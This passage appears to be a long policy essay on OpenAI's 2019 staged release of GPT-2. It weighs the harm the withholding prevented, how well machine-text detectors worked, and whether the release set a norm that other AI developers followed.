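The monitoring had limits, some of which OpenAI acknowledged. Skilled groups do not plan their operations on public forums, and the researchers said their findings did not rule out misuse by states. They knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The public also had only the smaller models for most of the year, so the little misuse observed was weak evidence of what people would have done with the full one. OpenAI also had an interest in finding minimal misuse, because that finding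 supported the release it was announcing that day.

The years after November 2019 provide a better test of the full model, since anyone could then download it. Neither Mowshowitz, who defends the caution, nor Clark, who has come to doubt it, describes any significant harm from GPT-2. If people did little damage with the full model once they had it, OpenAI probably prevented little actual harm by withholding it for a few months.

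Some misuse was possible without the withheld models. Adelani and others, in a study cited by Solaiman and colleagues, trained the smallest GPT-2 further on customer reviews and found that it could write convincing fake reviews for Amazon and Yelp. Anyone could download that model from the first day. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly learned to reproduce the ideology of each. Both studies show what a motivated group could have done, without giving evidence that any group did it.

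### How convincing the text was

OpenAI's partners at Cornell also compared GPT-2's news stories with real ones. In August, OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*. The 72 percent figure is for GPT-2 samples that a person had chosen, to imitate how a disinformation campaign might work at the time.

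In the version of the study that Solaiman and colleagues describe, the researchers gave each model the first paragraph or two of a real *Times* article, had it write 20 continuations, and kept only the three or four most readable. Readers found the chosen samples credible about 66 percent of the time for the second model and about 75 percent for the two largest, which was statistically similar to the rate for the real articles.

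The difference between the models matters more for the calculation than their difference from the *Times*. The second model had been public since May. If a propagandist could convince 66 percent of readers with it, the withheld models would have added about nine percentage points. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than one would expect from the alarm over a machine that writes like a journalist.

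In a follow-up study, the Cornell researchers removed the human editor and asked readers to explain their ratings. Many readers noticed errors or missing sources but dismissed them because the story seemed plausible. This helps explain why the models' scores were close, since larger models improved mainly in accuracy, which mattered less to readers than plausibility. It also suggests that a propagandist did not need the best model.

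The study measured belief and did not show that anyone would act on a false story or that GPT-2 would help a propagandist reach more readers. It is evidence of how much damage a misuser could do, but offers almost none about how likely misuse was. In August, OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", in the same announcement in which it released the third model. Monitoring of how people used GPT-2 had become more reassuring, even as research on its capabilities had become more worrying.

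### How well detectors worked

OpenAI hoped that others would use the delay to build defenses, and the most obvious one was software that recognizes machine-written text. Its first detector, published in May, used only the words and pairs of words in a text. According to Solaiman and colleagues, it correctly classified 88 percent of texts when the smallest model had written the fakes and 74 percent when the full model had, while guessing would have scored 50 percent. Its accuracy rose to at least 93 percent when the models chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, which makes text more predictable. In November, OpenAI published a stronger detector that was about 95 percent accurate on the full model's text.

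In August, OpenAI put the accuracy of existing methods in the low to mid-90s and estimated that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Suppose a website gets a million posts a day, of which 10,000 are machine-written. A detector that correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by real people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9 percent, it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 others, so about nine out of ten flags would be correct.

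A spammer could also make detection harder by training the model further. When OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the simple detector, its accuracy fell to 76 percent. Short texts were also harder to detect. The November detector needed about 70 words to exceed 90 percent accuracy, and many social media posts are shorter than that.

But a website can judge an account by all its posts together. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover's detector missed most of the text from their specially trained models but almost never flagged human writing. If such a detector flags even one or two percent of an account's posts, the website's operator has good reason to suspect that the account uses a language model. Operators also look at how quickly an account produces text and how many accounts share an internet address. OpenAI's researchers expected such evidence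 to remain central however good the detectors became.

Some critics argued that OpenAI's caution weakened defenses. Vanya Cohen, one of the students who had replicated GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. If Cohen was right, the defenses term in the calculation is negative. The Grover team had supported this view by reporting that a model was the best detector of its own text.

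OpenAI's later results partly contradict this. Solaiman and colleagues detected GPT-2's output more accurately by adapting RoBERTa, a public model built to read text rather than write it, than by adapting a GPT-2 model of the same size. Researchers building that kind of detector needed plenty of GPT-2's output but not its weights, and OpenAI had published samples from all four models in May. The samples were less helpful to researchers who wanted to train GPT-2 on new material or change how it chose its words, as a capable spammer would. The delay probably produced some useful detection research, but by OpenAI's own estimate the detectors were still far from good enough when it released the full model.

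### Which forecasts came true

In 2024, Clark went back over OpenAI's predictions. All the misuses on the February 2019 list had happened, from misleading news to phishing, but mostly with much better models released far later. Clark also judged them less serious, at least so far, than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use of language models was probably filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which had no malicious purpose and was not on the list.

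Clark traces the mistake to the kind of misuser OpenAI had in mind. Its staff had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology, but few organizations, even among intelligence agencies, have that much skill and money. Misuse became common when products such as ChatGPT let people use the technology without programming. Clark saw the same pattern in synthetic images, where abuse increased after people built simple websites for making them.

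OpenAI had partly foreseen this by the time it released the full model in November 2019. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that month that because usable text was hard to get from GPT-2, someone had a reason to build a public service that produced it in bulk. They warned that an easy interface could let unskilled people do harm, and called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict. After nine months of watching people use the smaller models, they explained the danger better than OpenAI had in its February announcement.

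Misuses that nobody had listed also appeared later. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through a hosted service that let it see directly how people used the model. Shevlane reports that OpenAI found users of a storytelling application creating sexually explicit stories involving children. In 2019, OpenAI could only watch public forums for signs of how people were using the GPT-2 models they had downloaded.

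Clark concluded that people who forecast AI misuse can get the type of misuse right but have a poor record on its timing, scale and severity. Estimating the harm prevented requires all of these. A correct list of misuses helps a developer decide what to watch for, but it does not show whether the danger is large or close enough to justify withholding the model.

People have also used the far stronger models of 2025 and 2026 for influence operations, fraud and phishing. This adds to the evidence that OpenAI named the right dangers, but it does not increase the harm OpenAI prevented by withholding GPT-2, because that delay was over by September 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

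## Judging by norms: the argument that early restraint changes later behavior

Withholding GPT-2 prevented little harm, but OpenAI also hoped to change how other laboratories publish. If even one later developer withheld a dangerous model because of what OpenAI did in 2019, the harm prevented could outweigh anything a spammer might have done with GPT-2. How plausible this is depends on what a norm is and how people come to follow one.

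### What counts as a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in *The Rules We Live By*. A rule of behavior is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain type of situation and prefer to follow it there on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people comply only to avoid possible sanctions, such as gossip or exclusion, while others accept the expectation as legitimate.

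By this definition, OpenAI's apparent rule of holding back when unsure about misuse is a norm among AI developers if enough of them would prefer to follow it when they believe their competitors follow it and expect them to as well. A norm can therefore exist even when everyone doubts that others will follow it and so nobody does.

Norms of this kind matter when people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. Suppose two laboratories have each built the same risky model. Both would be better off if neither published than if both did, but each would gain most by publishing alone. Applying Bicchieri's analysis to this case gives the following rankings from one laboratory's point of view.

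| Outcome | Self-interested laboratory | Norm-following laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Second best | Best |
| Both publish | Third best | Second best |
| It publishes and the other holds back | Best | Third best |
| It holds back and the other publishes | Worst | Worst |

When two laboratories are each deciding whether to publish a model, a self-interested one does better by publishing, whatever the other does. A norm-following one prefers to do what the other does. Two norm-following laboratories could therefore end up both publishing or both holding back, depending on what each expects of the other. A public act of restraint might shift those expectations even if the withheld model is harmless.

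People easily confuse norms with precedents, rules and signals. A precedent is an earlier case that others can cite or copy, whether or not anyone expects them to. A formal rule is written down and backed by official penalties, like OpenAI's contract with its research partners, which bound only those who signed it. A signal is an act from which observers infer something about whoever performs it, for example that OpenAI took safety seriously or had built something impressive. OpenAI could have set a precedent, enforced a contract and sent a signal without any other laboratory feeling that it ought to hold back.

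Surveys can measure part of a norm. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, included a question on whether research institutions should have "a strong norm or policy" of reviewing the ethics of work before publishing it. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree. Their answers show what they personally approved of, but people often misjudge what others approve of. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s with Oregon landlords, who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. To find out whether a norm of caution exists, a surveyor would also have to ask researchers what they think their colleagues do and expect.

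### How norms spread

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) described how norms spread among countries. First, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that some behavior is right or wrong, usually with the help of an organization. If the entrepreneurs persuade enough countries, others join in a cascade because they want to seem legitimate, fit in or be well regarded. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Many norms never get past the first stage.

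The tipping point between emergence and cascade rarely comes before about a third of countries have adopted the norm. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. It also matters which countries adopt a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a country critical if the norm's purpose would suffer without that country's adoption, though a cascade can happen without every critical country. Petrova found that the norms against land mines and cluster munitions spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed them.

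In 2019, OpenAI was at the first stage. The aim Brundage described to 80,000 Hours is that of a norm entrepreneur. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI also worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. OpenAI did not control this forum, which may have made its proposals look less self-serving.

The comparison with countries is weaker when compliance is partial. A ban on land mines saves lives even if some armies ignore it, but once one developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, however many others hold back. Partial compliance can still delay a release, but a restriction lasts only if nearly every capable developer takes part.

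### The case for starting early

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made an early version of the norm-setting argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Zelikman expected someone to put a copy of the model online within months, but still supported OpenAI's decision. GPT-2 was "a good toy example", in Zelikman's words, on which researchers could build expectations and guidelines for harder cases. Stated in full, the argument makes five claims:

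1. Some later models will be dangerous to release.
2. Norms take years to form, so developers have to start early.
3. A visible act of restraint helps a norm to form even when little is at stake.
4. A norm that forms when little is at stake will hold when much is.
5. The expected gain is greater than the cost.

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) pointed out that early work on norms is worth more if much more harmful systems are likely soon, and less if they are a long way off. In 2019, a critic could reasonably doubt that dangerous models were on the way. OpenAI's forecasts of harm from GPT-2 held up badly, but OpenAI could still be right that some successor will be dangerous, and this claim has become much easier to defend. In 2026 Anthropic at first gave only about 40 organizations access to Mythos, a model skilled at cybersecurity,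 because it feared that attackers would use it.

Norms can spread in months rather than years. About 60 countries supported a ban on land mines by May 1997, and 124 did by December. But developers who wait to set a norm until a model is obviously dangerous might act too late. Campaigners against land mines could show people pictures of victims of a weapon already in wide use, while equally vivid evidence about a model might appear only after someone had published its weights, when nobody could withdraw them. New norms also gain strength from older ones. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research which found that the norm against chemical weapons drew support from an existing prohibition on poison. A modest norm about language models might have helped a stricter one later in the same way.

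Whether a visible act of restraint helps depends on how others react to it. AI researchers already had a norm of sharing their work, and OpenAI had to depart from it to propose another. Finnemore and Sikkink found that norm entrepreneurs often break accepted standards on purpose, as the suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences. Ridicule for breaking a standard is therefore poor evidence that the new norm will fail. But research they review suggests that norms succeed more often when they are clear and specific, and when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. OpenAI's proposed norm of holding back when unsure was vague, and harm from a text generator would reach its victims only through many steps.

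Shevlane doubts that a large scientific field can coordinate on delaying a release. In 2020, one major machine-learning conference accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organizations. More than half of the papers at such conferences normally come from universities, where managers have little power to stop researchers from publishing and researchers' careers depend on it. The most convincing reply is that only the groups that can build a dangerous model need to follow the norm. If those are a few large companies, their managers can review papers before publication and block a release. This reply is stronger for later, more expensive models than for GPT-2, which students could copy with donated computing.

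Critics also objected that other groups would publish anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that researchers should ignore this consideration and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every group published because it expected the others to, all of them could end up worse off. The question is a good way to choose a norm to propose, but a laboratory that holds back while everyone else publishes gives up the benefits of publishing and may achieve nothing.

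### Cheap restraint and expensive restraint

The hardest claim to defend is that a norm formed when the stakes are low will hold when they are high. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, and withholding it brought the company a great deal of attention. A later developer might have to give up billions of dollars in revenue while its competitors launched similar products. OpenAI's restraint with GPT-2 is weak evidence that any developer would hold back under those conditions.

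Restraint is weak evidence that a laboratory is committed to caution when holding back requires little sacrifice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all laboratories are committed, meaning that they would accept real losses for the sake of caution. When the sacrifice is small, 90 percent of the committed laboratories hold back, and so do 60 percent of the rest, perhaps for the publicity. An observer who sees a laboratory hold back should then raise the probability that it is committed from 50 to 60 percent. When the sacrifice is large, suppose 70 percent of the committed laboratories hold back and only 5 percent of the others. The observer should then raise the probability from 50 to 93 percent.

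Bicchieri's account gives further reasons for doubt. People apply a norm to situations that resemble those in which they learned it, and executives may see little resemblance between a commercial launch and the publication of a research model in 2019. People often follow norms automatically, but they are more likely to deliberate when the consequences are important and lasting, so habit would help least with the most consequential releases. In the land-mine campaign, support from a country that neither made nor used mines was not critical. Britain and France both produced mines, and Finnemore and Sikkink think that their decision to back the treaty in 1997 may well have contributed to the cascade. OpenAI gave up little by holding back GPT-2, which made it more like a country with few mines.

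Supporters can reply that the reasons for restraint get stronger as the losses from it grow. A developer with a truly dangerous model has to fear the harm it could do, public anger and government action. A company that delays a product also loses much less if its rivals delay theirs, so a norm that leads each company to expect the others to wait reduces the loss for all of them. This point about rivals is the strongest reply, but it requires each company to believe that its rivals would accept a large loss, and GPT-2 could not give anyone reason to believe that.

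It is easier to accept the more modest claim that a low-stakes case can teach people to expect developers to consider misuse and explain their decisions. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such explanations as evidence that a norm exists, even when the country giving them does not comply. The United States kept its land mines in South Korea but felt it had to justify keeping them, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against them. Early restraint could plausibly lead developers to give reasons for what they release, but persuading them to accept large losses would probably take a series of cases in which developers gave up progressively more.

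### Connor Leahy's change of mind

Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, accepted the argument from norms in June 2019, though the argument from harm had not persuaded him. He had spent about 200 hours trying to replicate the full GPT-2, with free computing from Google that he valued at around $43,000. He distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's secrecy had made the project more attractive, because it was "much cooler to do something scary".

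Leahy (2019) announced the replication on 6 June. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone changed his mind, and he asked readers for arguments against publishing. He also emailed OpenAI, and as a result he had a video call with its staff by the next day. He found them friendly and much less like a faceless corporation than he had imagined. After hearing Clark's account of the possible misuses, he worried more about the harm but still intended to publish.

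He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who made the argument from norms. Shlegeris thought an easier way to produce "babbling text" was a small danger compared with far more powerful future systems, whose developers might rush to release them without being confident they were safe. On this view, OpenAI's staged release mattered because it was an early attempt to make delay acceptable.

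Leahy reversed his position immediately. He thought there was a small chance that GPT-2 would become a case study in setting norms, and he did not want to be the famous first person to defy one. He now hoped for a research community in which people unsure whether a system was dangerous could take time to find out without being mocked. He told Shevlane that the existing attitude was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and he felt he had been part of the problem. On 13 June he announced that he would withhold the model.

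By then Leahy also knew that his model was poor. In *Addendum*, posted the same day, he compared it with GPT-2 on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On the LAMBADA passages, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He thought someone might still use it as a shortcut to training a better model, and that publishing it would undermine his message in any case.

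In this case, an appeal to norms worked where an appeal to harm had failed, even though Leahy began by distrusting the laboratory. He heard the two arguments in separate conversations and could say which one had changed his mind, but the first conversation may have prepared him for the second. He had also invited people to persuade him, he admired the institute where Shlegeris worked, and he gave up little by withholding a weak model. One case cannot show how often the argument would work on people with more to lose, or on people who never ask for advice. Two months later, the graduate students who made a much better replication published it without discussing their plans with OpenAI's policy staff.

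Leahy was also trying to help start a norm rather than following one in Bicchieri's sense. He thought most researchers published everything, so a belief that others were holding back was not his reason for doing so. His decision is therefore evidence about how norms emerge, not about whether people obey them once they have spread.

Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built and released open language models, so he had not turned against publishing models in general. A podcast interview, *Connor Leahy on EleutherAI, Replicating GPT-2/GPT-3, AI Risk and Alignment*, covers the group's work on replicating GPT-3 and its reasons for releasing a large model. An online biography, *Connor Leahy*, lists him as US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction. These choices are consistent with his 2019 decision, because a developer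 can consider misuse carefully and still decide to publish.

### What a small change would be worth

The value of a norm-setting act can be written as a product:

*Norm value = change in the chance that a later developer holds back × chance that holding back matters × harm averted if it does*

Holding back a model prevents serious harm only if people would have seriously misused it and nobody else soon publishes an equally capable one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that both conditions hold, and the harm would be $10 billion. An act that makes the later developer one percentage point more likely to hold back is then worth 0.01 × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $10 million.

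In the earlier illustration, caution cost $110,000 a month in lost benefits plus $220,000 for the release process, so nine months of it would cost $1.21 million. If that caution prevented no harm from the model itself, it would break even by making the later developer about 0.12 percentage points (roughly one chance in 830) more likely to hold back. The table shows the net value for larger and smaller changes in that likelihood.

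| Chance that holding back matters | 0.1 points less likely to hold back | 0.1 points more likely | 1 point more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | −$2.21 million | −$0.21 million | +$8.79 million |
| 1 percent | −$1.31 million | −$1.11 million | −$0.21 million |

A very small change in behavior can thus justify the act, but nobody could measure it. Suppose 20 percent of developers with a risky model would hold back without the GPT-2 case, and 21 percent would with it. To detect that difference reliably with standard statistical methods, a researcher would need about 25,000 release decisions under each condition. Even a rise from 20 to 30 percent would take about 290 decisions under each. Developers make few decisions of this kind, and nobody can observe what they would have decided without the GPT-2 case.

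By the same arithmetic, the episode would be harmful if it provoked researchers into publishing even slightly more, or made them slightly less willing to believe the next warning. An advocate who relies only on a small probability and a very large harm can justify almost any gesture. To be convincing, the advocate also needs evidence of whether the episode made developers more or less cautious, such as interviews with people who made release decisions, internal policies that mention earlier cases, or developers' public explanations.

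A stronger norm can also do harm if developers abuse it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that people with a financial or social interest in a model could suppress unwelcome findings about it and call this responsible release. Others could exaggerate the dangers of work by marginalized researchers to keep it from the public. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that established review procedures could reduce the risk that laboratories would use concerns about misuse as an excuse for secrecy. In 2019, though, OpenAI decided for itself when caution was warranted.

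Whether holding back matters depends heavily on how many developers have the capability. Suppose each developer decides independently, and any one of them can make the capability available to everyone by publishing it. If three developers are each 80 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all three do is 51 percent. If a norm raises each developer's likelihood to 90 percent, that chance rises to 73 percent. With ten developers, the same improvement raises the chance that all hold back from 11 to 35 percent, and with fifty it stays below 1 percent. A norm against releasing weights is thus most useful when a dangerous model is so expensive that only a few organizations can build it.

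### Asilomar and software vulnerabilities

Scientists have restrained themselves before. In 1974, before anyone was known to have been hurt, a group of prominent biologists called for a voluntary pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines that researchers had to follow to receive its funding. This move from a voluntary pause to formal rules fits Finnemore and Sikkink's finding that most emerging norms need rules and organizations behind them before they spread.

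The main difference is where the danger arises. The biologists feared that a dangerous organism would escape, so they could reduce the risk with sealed rooms and weakened bacteria in laboratories they controlled. A language model becomes a risk to the public mostly after its developer deliberately lets people use it. Shevlane quotes J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a critic of Asilomar, who objected that the scientists had defined the problem as one for laboratories and the solution as one for themselves, leaving out ecologists and the public. A definition limited to the laboratory would leave out most of the danger from a language model.

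Responsible disclosure in computer security, which OpenAI cited in its announcement, is a closer match for staged release, because researchers who find a software flaw delay publication instead of stopping work. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that computer security already has procedures for this and organizations to manage them. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students behind the August replication, pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay is often only about a month, and criticized OpenAI for waiting much longer.

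But a software maker can usually fix the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that many computers install it automatically. Researchers therefore know what the delay is for and roughly when it should end. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete solution was to replace the system, which is expensive, so burglars could use the method long before most owners could protect themselves.

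GPT-2 was more like the master key than a software flaw, because no patch could stop people from believing convincing text. OpenAI therefore couldn't wait for a fix and had to decide for itself when to end the delay.

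## Whether other developers adopted the norm

No law or contract obliged other developers to follow OpenAI's example. Several still withheld models of their own in 2019 and 2020, and today the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret. Either fact could mean that a norm spread, but both could have other explanations.

### What would count as adoption

Developers adopted the norm if they held back models they would otherwise have published, gave misuse or OpenAI's example as their reason, lost something by holding back, and continued when competitors did not. Each of these signs is weak on its own. A company can withhold a model to protect its revenue and claim safety as the reason. Restraint is more convincing when the developer loses something by it, but it may last only until a rival appears.

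Competition is the hardest of these tests to apply. A developer that publishes a model after an equally capable one is already public has not broken the norm, because withholding it would protect almost nobody. The norm fails if developers release new capabilities for fear that a rival will do it first.

The norm has two parts, assessing misuse before publication and holding back if unsure. Several developers did the assessment but still published immediately.

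### Who held back in 2019 and 2020

The table shows the main cases from the year after OpenAI's announcement.

| Developer and model | Date | Weights of the largest version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, chatbot based on GPT-2 | May 2019 | Withheld | OpenAI's example |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI, Grover | May 2019 | Withheld from the public until September | Other researchers' concerns |
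| AI21 Labs, HAIM | August 2019 | Withheld | Respect for OpenAI's judgment |
| Nvidia, Megatron | August 2019 | Withheld | Fear of bad press, according to an OpenAI employee |
| Brown University students, OpenGPT-2 | August 2019 | Published | Copying GPT-2 was easy, and defenders needed the model |
| Salesforce, CTRL | September 2019 | Published | Scientific openness |
| Google, Meena | January 2020 | Withheld | Safety and bias |
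| Microsoft, Turing-NLG | February 2020 | Withheld | None given |

Hugging Face followed OpenAI most explicitly. In May 2019 it wrote that it was "aligning ourselves with OpenAI in not releasing a bigger model until they do". Commercial secrecy is an unlikely explanation, because the company was publicly committed to open software. An employee told Shevlane that Hugging Face had borrowed a lot from GPT-2 and thought it would be unfair to publish first. It also assumed that OpenAI would release the full model soon.

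AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people were overemphasizing the risk of fake news compared with the benefits of better writing tools, and it doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It still published only a small version of its text generator, out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues". This is probably the best evidence from 2019 of a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because AI21 complied with an expectation even though it disagreed with OpenAI about the danger. But it said it was following OpenAI's policy only "for now".

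The Grover team had a similar reason. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane he was not worried about the model but had heard that other language researchers were. He held back the largest version because publishing it immediately might "rub people the wrong way". He withheld it only in part. Zellers reported in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that he had shared the largest model with more than 30 research teams. The project's website also let anyone generate articles with the full-size model, at least for a time. The blog post *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector* described using it as "a bit like getting a back door to the full-size GPT-2". The team published the weights in September, two months before OpenAI released its own, and pointed out that similar models were already public.

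Zellers was uncomfortable having made up the access rules himself, because another group could choose different ones the next day. He wanted researchers to agree on shared rules. He suggested that reviewers could study a small version of a risky model and vote on whether to release the large one, but nobody built such a system in 2019.

The large companies explained their decisions less. Nvidia withheld the weights of Megatron, which had 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, attributed this to fear of bad publicity after GPT-2. But Nvidia published code that made it much easier to train such models, including copies of GPT-2. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that a high school student with enough money could train one using that code. Nvidia also sells the chips on which people train these models, so it gave up very little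 by keeping the weights.

In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was not offering a public demonstration of Meena, its 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, because of challenges with safety and bias. They added that Google was weighing the risks and benefits of publishing the weights and might publish them within months, but it never did. They mentioned GPT-2 only to compare its size with Meena's. Google was at least assessing risks before publication, as OpenAI had urged, but the challenges it described concerned the chatbot's own behavior rather than misuse by malicious people.

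Microsoft's Turing-NLG was larger still, with 17 billion parameters. In its announcement, *Turing-NLG*, Microsoft offered a private demonstration to a small group of academics. It also wrote that the results created new opportunities for itself and its customers. Cameron told Shevlane that Microsoft withheld the weights because it was concerned about text generation. But when a reporter asked about the company's plans, a spokesperson said there were no details to share, according to The Register's *Meet Clippy 9000* (2020). Without Cameron's remark, an outsider would probably assume that Microsoft withheld the weights out of ordinary commercial secrecy, and Cameron had some interest in believing that OpenAI's example had worked. Shevlane tried to interview the researchers behind these companies' models but could not.

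Microsoft and Facebook provided smaller examples. Microsoft published the weights of another chatbot, DialoGPT, but left out a short piece of code needed to generate replies. One of its creators then linked to replacements that others had written. Facebook withheld a 1.4-billion-parameter model that its researchers had trained with colleagues at Harvard for work on detecting machine-written text. It also withheld Pluribus, a program that plays poker better than professionals, reportedly because people could use it to cheat online.

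### Who published anyway

On 20 August 2019, OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible", and noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model the size of the full GPT-2. The Brown students released a model of that size two days later.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if GPT-2 was hard to copy. Two master's students with no experience of language modeling had copied it, they reasoned, so many other people could too. They also thought that publishing the model would help defenders. The Grover team had withheld its largest model but released its code, and this partial restraint made it easier for Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues to publish, because they adapted their program from that code.

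Salesforce's researchers rejected the norm itself. In *CTRL* (2019), they wrote that openness and replicability were central to science, and that history showed voluntary moratoriums to be a poor way of governing technologies with many uses. They published all their models, but they first had experts at the Partnership on AI review the release, and they held an exercise to imagine how people might misuse the model over the longer term. They also added a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force. According to Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, external members of the company's ethics council also advised it.

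OpenAI and the Partnership on AI started a project on publication norms in June 2019, and Solaiman and colleagues counted Salesforce's decision as a trial of the project's procedures. Within a few months, Salesforce had adopted the part of OpenAI's norm about assessing misuse but openly refused the part about holding back.

### Google's free computing

Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud computers. Leahy and the students got free computing from a Google program called TensorFlow Research Cloud. Leahy had nearly given up because the machines he was using had too little memory. When the program's staff asked about his work, he said he was copying GPT-2 and would need a much larger system, and they gave him one.

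Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, explained Google's motive to Shevlane. Google was competing with Nvidia, and for a time people could train models like GPT-2 much more easily on Google's chips than on Nvidia's. Each published replication advertised this advantage, and other researchers who built on the code would probably keep using Google's hardware. The students used about $500,000 worth of computing, most of which Gokaslan considered wasted. They trained ten models, and the first was the best.

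Google's staff feared bad press because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention, so they asked the students to release the model quietly. The students did, and nobody at Google seems to have asked them to wait. A few months later Google withheld Meena, which suggests that one department of a large company can follow a norm while another supports people who break it.

Clark suspects that OpenAI's caution provoked replications, and names CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover among them. The people involved partly confirm this. Leahy was attracted by the secrecy, and the Grover team built its own model partly because OpenAI had offered it only restricted access to GPT-2. But Google had a commercial reason to support such projects whatever OpenAI did, and Salesforce wanted a model whose output people could control better. Publishing the full GPT-2 in February would have made replication unnecessary,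 but it would not have reduced access, because everyone could have downloaded the model.

### The dinner of March 2019

In early March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI invited researchers to a dinner to discuss whether laboratories should review risky work before publishing it. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary company that had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough, including its code, data and trained model. The imaginary breakthroughs included a system for generating video and one for finding security flaws in software.

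The guests thought a review would probably delay publication by only months or years, since other laboratories would make similar progress, so they wanted to know what anyone could do with the extra time. Many also thought it was easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it, when leaks to the press could force a company to publish before it was ready.

In a short survey afterwards, 20 researchers split into three camps. One thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and the third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field was going to restrict publication, every organization should use the same standards.

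The survey was tiny and unscientific, but it is a rare direct measure of what researchers expected of one another in 2019. Each guest could see that there was no common expectation to follow. The dinner may still have had an effect. A Partnership on AI employee told Shevlane that one guest, who had designed the publication review at a major company's laboratory, left wanting to find out whether the review should include a check for malicious uses. Shevlane does not report whether the company added one.

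The common standards did not follow quickly. Solaiman and colleagues complained in November that they had largely been unable to find out how far other groups had got with copying GPT-2, because laboratories keep unfinished work private. That secrecy makes it hard for developers to follow a norm that depends on what others are doing. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* introduces the white paper that came out of the project begun in June. The white paper made six voluntary recommendations.

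### Impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. The organizers also let technical reviewers refer troubling papers to ethics experts. This could reasonably be seen as a success for OpenAI, and the Partnership on AI named both OpenAI's staged release and the NeurIPS impact statements as recent pilots.

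One of the organizers told Shevlane that the ethics review was a response to papers at the 2019 conference, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. The idea for the statements came from Hecht and colleagues, who proposed them in 2018, before OpenAI announced GPT-2. The controversy over GPT-2 may have made the organizers more receptive, but Shevlane's interviewee did not say so.

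*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10 percent of all papers, and 25 percent of theory papers, had no real statement, often only a remark that the requirement did not apply. On average, a statement used words for positive effects 4.6 times and words for negative effects 3.6 times.

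In 2021, the conference replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects. Similar practices spread to other conferences. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) notes that a major computer-vision conference "strongly encourages" authors to discuss ethical consequences. These measures made thinking about harm more routine but did little to limit what people published. Shevlane found that reviewers usually asked authors to change their wording, and that a poor statement was not a reason to reject a paper.

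### From GPT-3 to LLaMA

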